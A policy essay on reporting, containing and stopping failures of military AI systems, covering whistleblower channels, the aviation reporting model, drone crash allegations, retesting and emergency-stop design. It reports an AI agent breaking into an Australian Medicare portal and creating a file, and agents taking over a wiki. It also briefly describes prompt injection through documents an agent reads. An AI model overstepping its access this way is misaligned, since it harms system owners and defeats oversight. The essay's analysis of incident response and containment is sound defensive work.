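Britain's defence AI policy relies more on named people than on deadlines. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires its main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation develops and uses AI. Projects with the most serious ethical risks go to senior officials or ministers for approval. The forces' older safety rules also cover accidents and near misses, so a crew whose drone malfunctions would file the same kind of air safety report as any other crew. An engineer with concerns can approach the named officer, but may be reluctant to because the officer belongs to the same organisation as the people who want the system in service.

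### What happens to the person who reports

Organisations can only report what their own people tell them, so the House bill would set up a protected reporting channel for service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. If they report in good faith, the department could not punish them or their companies "on the basis of that report alone".

The word "alone" weakens that promise. Suppose a drone operator reports that she dismissed a warning before the aircraft left its zone. The department could not punish her for reporting this, but it could arguably punish her for dismissing the warning, using logs it examined only because she came forward. Wiley Rein warned contractors that the wording may protect them less than they hope.

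The protection also covers only retaliation by the department, so a vendor could still fire an engineer for making a report. A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who disclose a violation of law related to a contract or a substantial danger to public safety. That law might not cover a near miss by an unreliable classifier, and the intelligence agencies' contractors come under different rules. The House bill calls for procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information, but it does not guarantee that the reporter's name will stay secret or set out a remedy for retaliation by the department.

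Gillibrand's bill does not protect individual employees. SB 53 protects those who work on the most serious risks at frontier developers, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI's own *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise good-faith safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved, and it counts isolating someone for doing so as retaliation. But it does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so an employee who gets a bad review after raising a concern would have to prove that the two were connected.

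### How aviation persuades pilots to report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. According to an FAA circular quoted by NASA, the FAA reasoned that this would guarantee anonymity and so bring in more reports.

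For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude describes the event on a form and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone her to clarify a detail. They then return the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* stores the account without identifying details. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the FAA without saying who reported it.

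In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way and finds that she broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence as long as she filed her report within ten days. She loses this protection if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event was an accident or a crime, if it showed that she was not competent to fly, or if the FAA had found her in violation of a rule in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

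The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's newsletter *Callback*. NASA does not check whether the reports are true, and some pilots surely file mainly to get the immunity. The reports are therefore much more useful for learning how things go wrong than for estimating how often.

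### Adapting the system to classified work

A military version would need a recipient with security clearances and no stake in the outcome. The House bill's designated official would have the clearances, but would also coordinate the response, which can include restricting a system's deployment. A crew that likes its drone would hesitate to report problems to someone who could restrict its use, much as pilots were wary of the FAA in 1975. A separate office could receive the reports, remove the names and pass the rest to the official. The services' safety centres could plausibly host this office, and the US Navy has long accepted anonymous hazard reports from aircrews, on a form nicknamed "Anymouse".

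Removing names would protect people less than it does in civil aviation. A report about a misread altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots. But if only four people operated a drone on a given night, their commander could use the date alone to guess who wrote the report. Analysts would have to remove the date, place and unit as well, or combine several similar reports into one. They would still have to keep the model's version number and the conditions in which it failed, because engineers need them to find the fault.

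Some programmes are so secret that only people on an approved list may discuss them. An operator who described a fault in one of these to an official not on the list would commit a security violation, regardless of the bill's good-faith provisions. The receiving office would need a few people cleared for every such programme, or a way for operators to say only that they have something to report and wait for a cleared person to call.

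Immunity also could not cover possible war crimes, which American forces must already report. Aviation has a similar exception for crimes and accidents, but the exception would matter more in targeting, where an operator may not know whether a mistaken strike was lawful. Operators would probably use the channel mostly for near misses, and only if they knew beforehand which events were not protected.

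### Shield AI's crashes

Shield AI, an American company, makes the V-BAT, a drone that costs about $1 million. According to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (2026), crashes during testing or training destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's internal fleet in 18 months. At least three employees who had raised safety concerns were fired or left. One of them, former product manager Jacob Miller, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that he was fired for raising air-safety concerns and that the company falsified or deleted crash-report data to make the drone look better to military customers.

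Shield AI told Reuters that it has a strong safety record, that "operational mishaps are common" for this kind of drone and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. It did not comment on the crashes in its own fleet but said its customers had experienced only ten mishaps since early 2025. It says Miller's claims lack merit, and they remain unproven. The crash count comes from two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters did not establish how many of the crashes, if any, were caused by the drone's autonomous software. A test fleet should also crash more often than a customer's fleet because it is flown to find faults, but the crash rates can't be compared without the hours each fleet flew.

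Even so, the incentives for honest reporting are poor. The company wrote and reviewed its own crash reports while trying to sell the drone, and its staff knew that colleagues who complained had lost their jobs. Reuters also reported that in July 2025 a V-BAT failed to detect a small plane during a test of its ability to avoid other aircraft, and the plane had to steer clear. Two employees were aboard the plane, and one had brought his young son. They knew more about the near miss than anyone, but reporting it outside the company would have exposed both their employer and the decision to take a child along.

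Neither bill would have helped much. Gillibrand's would probably not apply to a drone maker. The House programme covers AI systems "within the Department of Defense", which may not include drones that a company flies for its own tests. The programme's ban on retaliation also does not apply to private employers. A Pentagon spokesperson, asked about a newer Shield AI aircraft expected to use the V-BAT's flight controls, told Reuters that the department had a mandate to "embrace risk, break things" and deliver quickly. A buyer can reasonably accept many crashes in testing only if the seller reports them all.

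### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The portal is civilian, but OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from emails tabled in Australia's parliament, which show unusually clearly where the delays occurred.

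Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

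OpenAI blamed the delay between discovery and notice on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough. The minister responsible also admitted a weakness on the government's side, saying that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

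A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to give notice by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery or the nine days inside the government. Most deadlines start at discovery, so a company that monitors its systems badly can miss a breach for months without breaking the rule. A recipient that checks its mail only once a day can waste much of the time a strict deadline saves. Had Gillibrand's bill been in force, it might have required a report of unauthorised autonomous action within seven days, but to the Pentagon rather than Australia.

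OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September, six days after the email. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, although they include the ones that matter most to other people, in which the company may have to notify an outsider. These targets are for publication, and the company can warn a victim privately sooner.

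Voluntary reporting also lets the company decide what counts as an incident. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and later said this was not a security incident. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them.

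Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese says reporting will be mandatory, but the recommendation the government accepted was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The deadline is undecided, but companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an arrangement similar to the one aviation offers pilots.

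### Why more reports can be good news

The House bill would require the department to tell Congress every year how many reports it received. A rising number may be a sign of success, although some members will see it as failure.

Suppose a drone fleet has 200 reportable events in a year and its operators report 10% of them, or 20. The next year, engineers fix some faults and events fall to 150, while a new protected channel raises the reporting rate to 40%. The official now receives 60 reports, three times as many as the year before, although there were a quarter fewer events.

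The official sees only the 20 and 60 reports, not the 200 and 150 events. To estimate what share of events operators report, auditors could pick events at random from the drones' own logs and check how many of them had been reported. If they found reports for 3 of 30 logged events in the first year and 12 of 30 in the second, that would be good evidence that operators had become more willing to report. It would not prove that the fleet was safer, because with a sample that small, the second year's reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, and the 60 reports could represent between about 100 and 240 events.

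A falling count is just as ambiguous. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a voluntary scheme for American charter and business aviation, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested seasonal effects, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. The trade publication AIN (2025) considered lower participation more likely, because NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. The foundation's next review, ACSF (2026), concluded that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed. Congress would learn more from the Pentagon's annual count if it came with hours of use and the results of log audits, neither of which the House bill requires.

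### What contractors object to

Contractors worry that they will lose business if they report faults honestly. A vendor that reports 40 faults may look worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival isn't looking for them. Wiley Rein expects such worries could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The existing cyber rules partly address the problem by barring officials from treating a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the company's security was inadequate. The Pentagon could go further by keeping raw report counts out of contract award decisions and penalising companies that hide known faults. It could not promise to ignore the faults themselves, because a buyer needs to know if a product is dangerous.

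Seventy-two hours may also be too short to establish what happened. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it needed weeks to check the facts. But Gillibrand's bill requires vendors to report only what they know at the time, and a short provisional warning would have let Services Australia start checking its server in August. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a commander may respond by switching off a system that works. The recipient can reduce that risk by marking first reports as unconfirmed.

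The complaint about vague duties is stronger. The Pentagon would have 90 days to publish guidance with examples of reportable incidents, but contracts signed from the 30th day would already contain the duty to report. For up to two months, vendors would have to guess what a "reasonable person" would consider material. Congress could fix this by delaying the seven-day duty until the guidance is published, while keeping the 72-hour duty for theft and tampering, which are easier to recognise.

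Companies also fear that their trade secrets will leak and that they will have to report the same event to several agencies. Both bills require procedures to protect proprietary information, but a report could still leak from any of the six or more offices that receive it, or from the two congressional committees that receive a summary. The concern about duplication is also fair. Under Gillibrand's bill, vendors would say whether they have told another agency, but all their other reporting duties would remain. A theft of weights could therefore require one report under the bill, another under the Pentagon's cyber rule and perhaps a third to California. A shared form would remove much of the extra work without weakening any deadlines.

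## Containing a failure and returning the system to service

People usually have to act on a report before they know what went wrong. The definition of "AI incident response" in the White House's NSPM-11 is broad enough to allow this, because it covers both malfunctions and attacks, whether or not anyone intended the result. It also includes "spillage", which is classified information reaching a system that is not authorized to hold it.

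The definition omits several steps a unit would have to take, such as containing the damage, warning other users and keeping evidence. It also starts from degraded performance, so it may not cover an agent that works quickly and accurately outside its approved limits. A fuller playbook would have nine steps: detect the problem, judge how serious it is, contain it, notify the people affected, preserve evidence, continue the mission by other means, correct the fault, retest the system and return it to service. Several steps will overlap, but a small night shift needs to know which to do first.

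### Why the first moves should suit both a fault and an attack

If targeting software starts labelling fuel trucks as missile launchers, the cause could be a bad update, a new camera, a type of truck that wasn't used in training, or an enemy tampering with the data. The wrong labels look the same in every case, and engineers may need days to compare the model with its approved copy, trace recent changes and replay the images. The cause is harder to find with agents, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads (a *prompt injection*). The agent then does the damage under its own valid login, and the network shows no sign of a break-in.

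A team that mistakes an attack for a bug may restart the system with the intruder still inside. The safest first steps are therefore those that help in either case: limiting what the system can do, copying its current state, switching to the fallback and warning the units that rely on it. Restoring a backup can wait, since the backup may contain the same tampered files. Warning the units is the hardest step because an attack calls for secrecy and a bug does not. A reasonable compromise is to tell them to stop relying on the system without explaining why.

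### What the official guidance covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guide to incident response. The latest edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to state in contracts whether a service provider may switch off a service on its own authority. It also recommends sharing lessons as soon as responders learn them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months.

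All this is useful for AI, but the guide covers only cybersecurity events. It defines an incident as an event that either threatens information or systems "without lawful authority" or breaches law or policy. If an agent corrupts records it has permission to edit because the model misinterpreted its task, the event may meet neither test. The guide also does not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve. It contains few step-by-step instructions because the details change too often for one document to stay current.

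Other federal guidance has a similar emphasis. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems, but it does not help a commander decide when a system is safe to restart. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to CISA's general response playbooks and having agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers. It also called for standards and portable "fly-away kits" for response teams.

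In 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, argued that the usual cycle of response still works but that each phase needs rethinking. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, identified four weak points:

- warning signs may appear in the model's reasoning
- containment has to restrict what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating part of a network is not enough
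- recovery has to produce evidence for the people who oversee the system, as well as repaired software
- investigators cannot reconstruct a failure unless someone set up the right records beforehand

These are proposals from two speakers who both work for companies that sell related services. But Lambros is surely right about authorisation, because an agent with a valid login can do a lot of damage without leaving its own part of the network.

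The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide, DoD (2025), covers every AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates for it. But it is advice that each part of the department can adapt, and it does not apply retroactively to systems already in use. It also sets no expectations for performance, so a model could satisfy it and still often be wrong.

Congress was firmer in section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which gave the department until mid-June 2026 to adopt an AI security policy. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the section in full as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address threats such as model tampering and prompt injection, along with testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training, but the section does not list incident response. Military units can therefore find a good deal of official advice about intruders, but little about a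 model that fails on its own.

### Detecting, judging and containing

The first person to notice a problem is often someone who uses the system's output, such as a mechanic or an analyst. A vendor can sometimes spot a fault sooner by comparing data from many customers, but it usually cannot monitor a classified network. Detection often fails because people explain away an odd result or assume that someone else has reported it. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require procedures for sending uncertain or anomalous outputs to another person for review.

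A duty officer then gives the incident a provisional grade, based on the possible harm and the remaining safeguards. She also needs an up-to-date inventory showing who else runs the same version of the model. Her most likely mistake is waiting until the cause is known, since she can judge the danger without it.

Whoever has authority on that shift is responsible for containment. The mildest option is to require a person to approve each action. Stronger options are to withdraw the system's permission to change data or release weapons, go back to an earlier version, or stop the system altogether. Each option has risks. An agent stopped halfway through a transfer may have deducted parts from one depot without adding them to another. An earlier version may have the same fault. Isolating a database can spread the disruption to other systems that depend on it.

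The U.S. Senate text of Gillibrand's bill would require the person accountable for a high-consequence system to have the "authority and practical ability" to pause it. Practical ability matters because a colonel with the authority to pause a system at three in the morning cannot do so without knowing whom to call.

### Notifying, keeping evidence and carrying on

The response team should first warn the people about to act on the system's output, who need the warning most. It should tell them which system and version is suspect, since when, and what to stop doing. It should then warn network defenders, the office that manages the system, and the vendor. A common error would be to brief senior officers before users. Another would be to send the warning over the affected network, where an intruder could read it.

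Administrators should copy the logs, the data and the model's exact configuration before they repair anything. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a civilian bill that would similarly require the preservation of forensic records, as well as a graduated framework for responding to AI-driven cyber incidents. But copying takes time, so if a ship needs its defences back within a minute, the crew should restore them and accept that some evidence will be lost.

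Meanwhile, operations staff have to keep the mission going with manual work, older software or another model. NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors, which makes a substitute easier to find. But a second model given the same corrupted data may make the same mistakes, and it may not have been tested for the job.

Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures for a high-consequence system to be ready before deployment and to cover degraded performance, anomalous behaviour, compromise and failure. The department would also have to specify when operators must deactivate the system, and describe the system's main fallbacks to Congress. But the bill does not require anyone to rehearse a fallback, and it does not specify how long a fallback must last.

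The bill also leaves unclear whether the requirement would cover logistics. Its definition of a high-consequence use mentions "mission-critical logistics", but logistics is not on the list of categories the secretary of defense must designate. An agent that manages spare parts might be exempt unless the secretary chose to add it.

### Correction and the three response levels

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lets the programme's designated official decide how widely to apply a correction, but gives no criteria for choosing between a local, programme-level and department-wide response. Presumably, a misaligned camera on one drone would need a local response, a fault in that drone's navigation software would need a programme-level one, and a flaw in a general-purpose model that many offices use would need a department-wide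 one.

For programme-level and department-wide cases, the official would coordinate whatever fixes, retesting or restrictions the secretary considers appropriate. Department-wide cases would also require a written corrective action plan and validation that any measures in the plan are in place "before continued operational use". The bill does not prescribe a response to local cases.

Read literally, the validation rule requires every affected system to stop until the fix is in place. That is sensible for an office agent but could be disastrous for a missile defence system under attack, and the text has no waiver. An official could avoid a shutdown by labelling the case programme-level. The rule also requires proof only that a measure is in place, not that it works, so a unit could install a useless patch, record the installation and resume using the system.

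The levels reflect a problem's reach rather than its severity, so a fatal fault in one type of drone might not require a corrective plan. Congress could fix most of this by requiring a plan for any serious incident, asking for evidence that the correction works, and letting a named senior official approve continued use for a limited time. Section 1513 of the same bill already requires the department to set safeguards for "conditional or temporary operational use" of weapons and targeting systems, but does not connect them to the incident programme.

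### An agent on a logistics network

In this invented example, an air force uses an AI agent on a classified network to manage spare parts for 12 bases. Each night the agent looks for duplicate records and merges them.

At 02:00 the agent starts merging the records of two hydraulic seals that look alike but withstand different pressures. Nobody notices until 07:10, when a mechanic opens a package and sees the wrong number stamped on the seal. The supply sergeant finds nine more suspicious changes, all made under the agent's account, and at 07:30 he calls the duty officer at the logistics command.

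By 07:40 she has graded the incident as high, because the wrong seal could fail in flight and the mechanic's check was the last safeguard. She does not know whether the agent is faulty or an intruder is using its account. At 07:45 administrators withdraw the account's permission to change records and block it from other systems. They leave the agent running so they can copy its working memory.

By 08:00 her staff are phoning the bases, because an intruder might be reading email. They tell mechanics to set aside any hydraulic parts issued since 02:00, then alert the network defenders, the programme office and the vendor's only engineer with a clearance. At 08:20 an administrator offers to restore the previous night's backup. The duty officer refuses and has the team copy everything first, because the restore would overwrite the altered records and erase the morning's genuine orders.

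Starting at 09:00, clerks work from a read-only copy of the previous day's records. They can handle about 300 requests a day, compared with the agent's usual 900, so they prioritize requests for aircraft due to fly that day.

At 11:00 a comparison with the backup shows that the agent changed 4,100 records overnight. Five clerks check a random sample of 200, at about three minutes each, and find 12 errors by 13:00. That suggests roughly 250 bad records, plausibly between 140 and 420. Checking every change would take about 205 hours of work, so the duty officer decides to reverse them all and have the correct ones redone later. Engineers reverse the changes on a copy of the records, compare it with the stock on the shelves at two bases, and put it into use at 16:00.

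The database is now correct, but 31 wrong seals have already left the warehouse. Mechanics have to trace each one, and two aircraft stay grounded because they have some of the wrong seals installed.

At 10:00 the next day, analysts find a note, uploaded to a supplier's catalogue the evening before the failure, that describes the two seals as interchangeable. An enemy could have planted it, so the analysts call the supplier on a number they already have. They learn that one of the supplier's engineers wrote the note about an older aircraft. The agent had applied it to every aircraft in the fleet.

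The incident was therefore a malfunction, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness by planting a similar note. Any office whose agents use this model to read outside documents may be exposed, so the House programme's official might well call for a department-wide response. A faster emergency stop would have helped very little, because the agent ran for more than five hours before anyone noticed and only 35 minutes after the mechanic did. Requiring a person to approve changes to flight-critical parts would have prevented most of the danger.

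### What retesting must show

That approval rule is also the easiest correction to test. The model stays the same, so its earlier test results still hold, and testers can concentrate on whether the agent can get around the new rule. If the vendor retrains the model instead, the corrected agent is in effect a new system, which may handle supplier notes better but do something else worse.

Testers should start by running the original catalogue through the old version many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the old version never repeats the mistake, the test has not reproduced the fault, and the new version's success doesn't show that the fault is fixed. The vendor therefore has to keep the old version available. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves,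 so a vendor should not be able to install a correction unannounced.

The new version also has to cope with notes it has not seen before. Suppose the old version wrongly acted on one supplier note in 400. If testers try 200 notes on the new version and see no errors, they may feel reassured. But a model with no improvement at all would pass that test with probability

(1 − 1/400)^200 ≈ 0.61

or about three times in five. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 400, they need about 1,200 notes without an error, since (1 − 1/400)^1200 ≈ 0.05. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

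Those figures hold only if the test notes resemble the ones the agent will process in use. An enemy would look for the wording most likely to fool the model, so a good score on ordinary notes is weak evidence of security. A separate team has to write hostile notes and keep changing them. Testers should also repeat the agent's original acceptance tests and check that the stop control and the fallback still work with the new version.

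The Pentagon has no common standard for passing such a test, so for now each programme largely has to set its own passing score. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, that the department has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which would probably exclude an agent that a few dozen supply specialists run.

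The House bill aims to put new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That goal is compatible with careful retesting if most tests run automatically. But a corrected model may include dozens of unrelated changes, which testers would also have to check.

The official who accepted the risk of using the system should decide when it returns to service, based on evidence from testers who do not work for the vendor. In the example, the agent might spend a week only proposing changes, then regain permission to edit records for low-risk parts, and finally for flight-critical ones. Each stage needs a set error rate at which the agent loses that permission. The main danger is impatience, because an official under pressure to move fast could easily skip a stage. Basumallik and colleagues quote an example of such pressure, a January 2026 strategy memo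 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins".

### Drills

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024 while preparing its playbook. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency. This can reveal that nobody on the night shift is authorized to withdraw an agent's permissions, or that the vendor's only engineer with a security clearance is on holiday. At the NIST workshop, Saul recommended including the engineers who build and maintain models, because many have never taken part in an incident response.

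Organisers should vary whether a drill simulates a malfunction or an attack, and should not tell participants which they face. Otherwise a team of network defenders will probably look for an intruder every time.

Only a live drill can show whether the fallback works. The logistics command could switch off its agent for a day and count how many requests the clerks complete. The drill would delay some repairs, so it makes sense to start on a quiet day, but a later drill should be held during a busy week. The command also has to repeat the drill as staff change. Clerks who kept the records by hand before the agent arrived might manage 300 requests a day, but two years later many of them will have moved on, and their replacements may never have done the job without the agent.

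## Stopping autonomous weapons and vehicles

An administrator can make an office agent harmless by withdrawing its permissions, even if it keeps running. A drone in flight still has height, speed, fuel and perhaps a missile, and if it switches off, it falls onto whatever is below. Stopping a weapon or vehicle in an emergency therefore means choosing among several safe states, and designers have to make most of that choice before the machine leaves its base.

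### Choosing a safe state

| Safe state | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire but keep moving | An armed patrol boat | A crew under attack loses part of its defence |
| Break off the current attack | A guided missile in flight | The missile still comes down somewhere |
| Loiter | An aircraft with spare fuel and a fault that may clear | Fuel runs out, or an enemy finds the aircraft |
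| Return to base | A vehicle that still knows its position | A faulty, armed machine heads for its own side |
| Land or stop the engine | A ground vehicle or small quadcopter | It blocks a road or shipping lane, or an enemy captures it |
| Disarm the warhead | A munition that has missed | Somebody still has to find and remove it |
| Self-destruct | A mine, or a rocket on a test range | Debris hurts people, and investigators lose evidence |

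The right state also changes during a mission. If a strike drone develops a fault on the runway, the obvious response is to cut the engine. Ten minutes later, over a suburb, that would be the worst option, and the drone should fly to an empty area or go home. Over enemy territory, its owners might prefer a crash at sea to a soft landing that lets the enemy recover the technology. Once the drone has fired a missile, stopping the drone achieves little. But crews who guide missiles by laser can pick an empty patch of ground beforehand and steer the missile there if a civilian walks into view.

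When nobody knows the cause of a fault, the best first choice is usually a state that the operator can reverse, such as holding fire or loitering. Unlike self-destruction, these states allow a drone to resume its mission.

Designers have a good reason to limit the number of safe states, because each extra one costs money to test. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls the table of how a system can move between operating states a "state transition matrix". Six states allow 6 × 5 = 30 possible moves, and a seventh adds 12 more. Under the directive, the department's director of operational testing can require separate tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again.

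### What sets off a stop

The simplest trigger for a shutdown is an operator's command. It needs a working link, a receiver that the fault hasn't disabled, and a person who notices the problem in time. The drone also needs to send a reply, because an operator who gets no answer can't tell whether it has stopped, is still stopping or never received the command.

*Lost link*, the loss of the communications connection between a remote system and its operator, triggers a preset routine. Links often drop for ordinary reasons, such as a hill blocking the signal, so a typical routine starts with a short wait. The aircraft may then climb to regain contact, fly to a preset holding point, circle there and return home. In the United States, its transponder can send the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the operator has lost contact. The plan needs updating during the flight because a route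 home that was clear at take-off may cross a battle two hours later.

A time limit works without a communications link. When a clock runs out, the machine loses its permission to fire or ends its mission. Clocks are cheap and hard to spoof, but a time limit does not adjust to events. A 20-minute permission to fire may expire in the middle of an attack, or stay valid for 19 minutes after a bus full of civilians arrives.

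Geographic limits, or geofences, have to begin working before the machine reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone flies straight at the edge of its zone at 50 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 30 metres, and its computer takes two seconds to respond, which adds 100 metres. If it then banks at 30 degrees, its turning radius is

r = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 m

so it has to start the process about 570 metres inside the line. At twice the speed the turning radius alone is nearly 1.8 kilometres. A planner who draws the fence exactly along an international border will get incursions from a drone that is working normally.

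Test ranges add a *flight termination system*, which can destroy a rocket or drone or force it down. It has its own receiver, antenna and battery, so a bug in the flight computer shouldn't disable it. American rules for the riskiest commercial rocket launches require the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving this in flight would take thousands of trials, so engineers rely on component tests and analysis instead.

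Some newer systems carry a computer that determines when to end the flight without human input. On the first full Starship launch, in April 2023, SpaceX's automatic system set off its charges, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 more seconds before it broke up. Because a stop can come late even when the trigger works, engineers have to test the whole sequence, up to the moment when the machine is no longer dangerous.

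In June 2026 the White House ordered a roadmap for AI computing that was to include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress paid for it. Such a range would be a sensible place to test stop systems. Flight termination is harder to use on combat drones, because each drone would carry extra explosive and a receiver that an enemy would want to access.

*Self-deactivation* disables a weapon without detonating it when a component it needs, usually a battery, runs down. The best-developed rules for this are those for mines.

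### The mine rules

A mine is a weapon that acts without an operator, and for more than a century governments have been trying to limit how long mines stay dangerous. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the fighting ended.

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Because the hour begins when control is lost, this is an early form of lost-link rule, which sets what an unmanned system must do when it loses contact with its operator. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, a situation similar to a drone leaving its permitted zone. Torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

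The convention sets no acceptable failure rate, and it applies only if every country in the war has joined it. It gave countries with older mines no deadline for converting them beyond "as soon as possible".

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in May 1996, sets exact limits on how many anti-personnel mines may remain active after a given time. The limits apply to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to hand-laid mines outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

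If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month and up to ten after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup must work in at least 99 of every 100 mines that fail to self-destruct.

A battery makes a particularly good backup here because a flat battery, which could prevent the self-destruct charge from firing, would also prevent the mine from firing. Drones don't get this benefit automatically. A drone with a flat battery falls to the ground, but its warhead stays dangerous unless the fuse also needs power.

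These are design standards, and mines may perform worse after a winter in mud than they do in a test. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which the United States never joined. Still, the protocol gives inspectors a number, "one in 1,000", to test a batch of mines against. The rules on autonomous weapons have no such number, and inspectors cannot test a drone against a requirement for "appropriate" controls.

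### How much a second channel helps

The protocol requires two mechanisms because any single mechanism will sometimes fail. The same reasoning applies to a drone that can be stopped by, for example, either a radio command or an onboard timer.

If each channel fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000. But channels often share something, such as a battery, a software update or the technician who installed them both. Reliability engineers commonly handle this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If p is each channel's failure rate and β is a tenth, the chance that both fail is

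βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

or about once in 900. The shared causes have made the pair eleven times less reliable.

Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would barely help. The chance that all three fail would be about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent. Halving the shared fraction to 5% instead would reduce the chance of total failure to about one in 1,700. A designer with money for only one improvement should usually make the channels more different from each other.

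Testing is unlikely to reveal shared causes of failure. In 1,000 trials, testers should expect about one double failure with shared causes and 0.1 without them, so a run with no double failures would be only weak evidence that there are none. With shared causes present, testers would need nearly 2,800 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a double failure. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the drawings and the software.

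These differences matter because the fleets are growing. The Legal 500 reports that the administration's 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative. If operators had to stop drones 100,000 times, independent channels would fail together about ten times, and the channels with shared causes of failure would do so about 108 times.

More channels also mean more false stops. Suppose each channel wrongly triggers a stop on one flight in 200, and all failures are independent.

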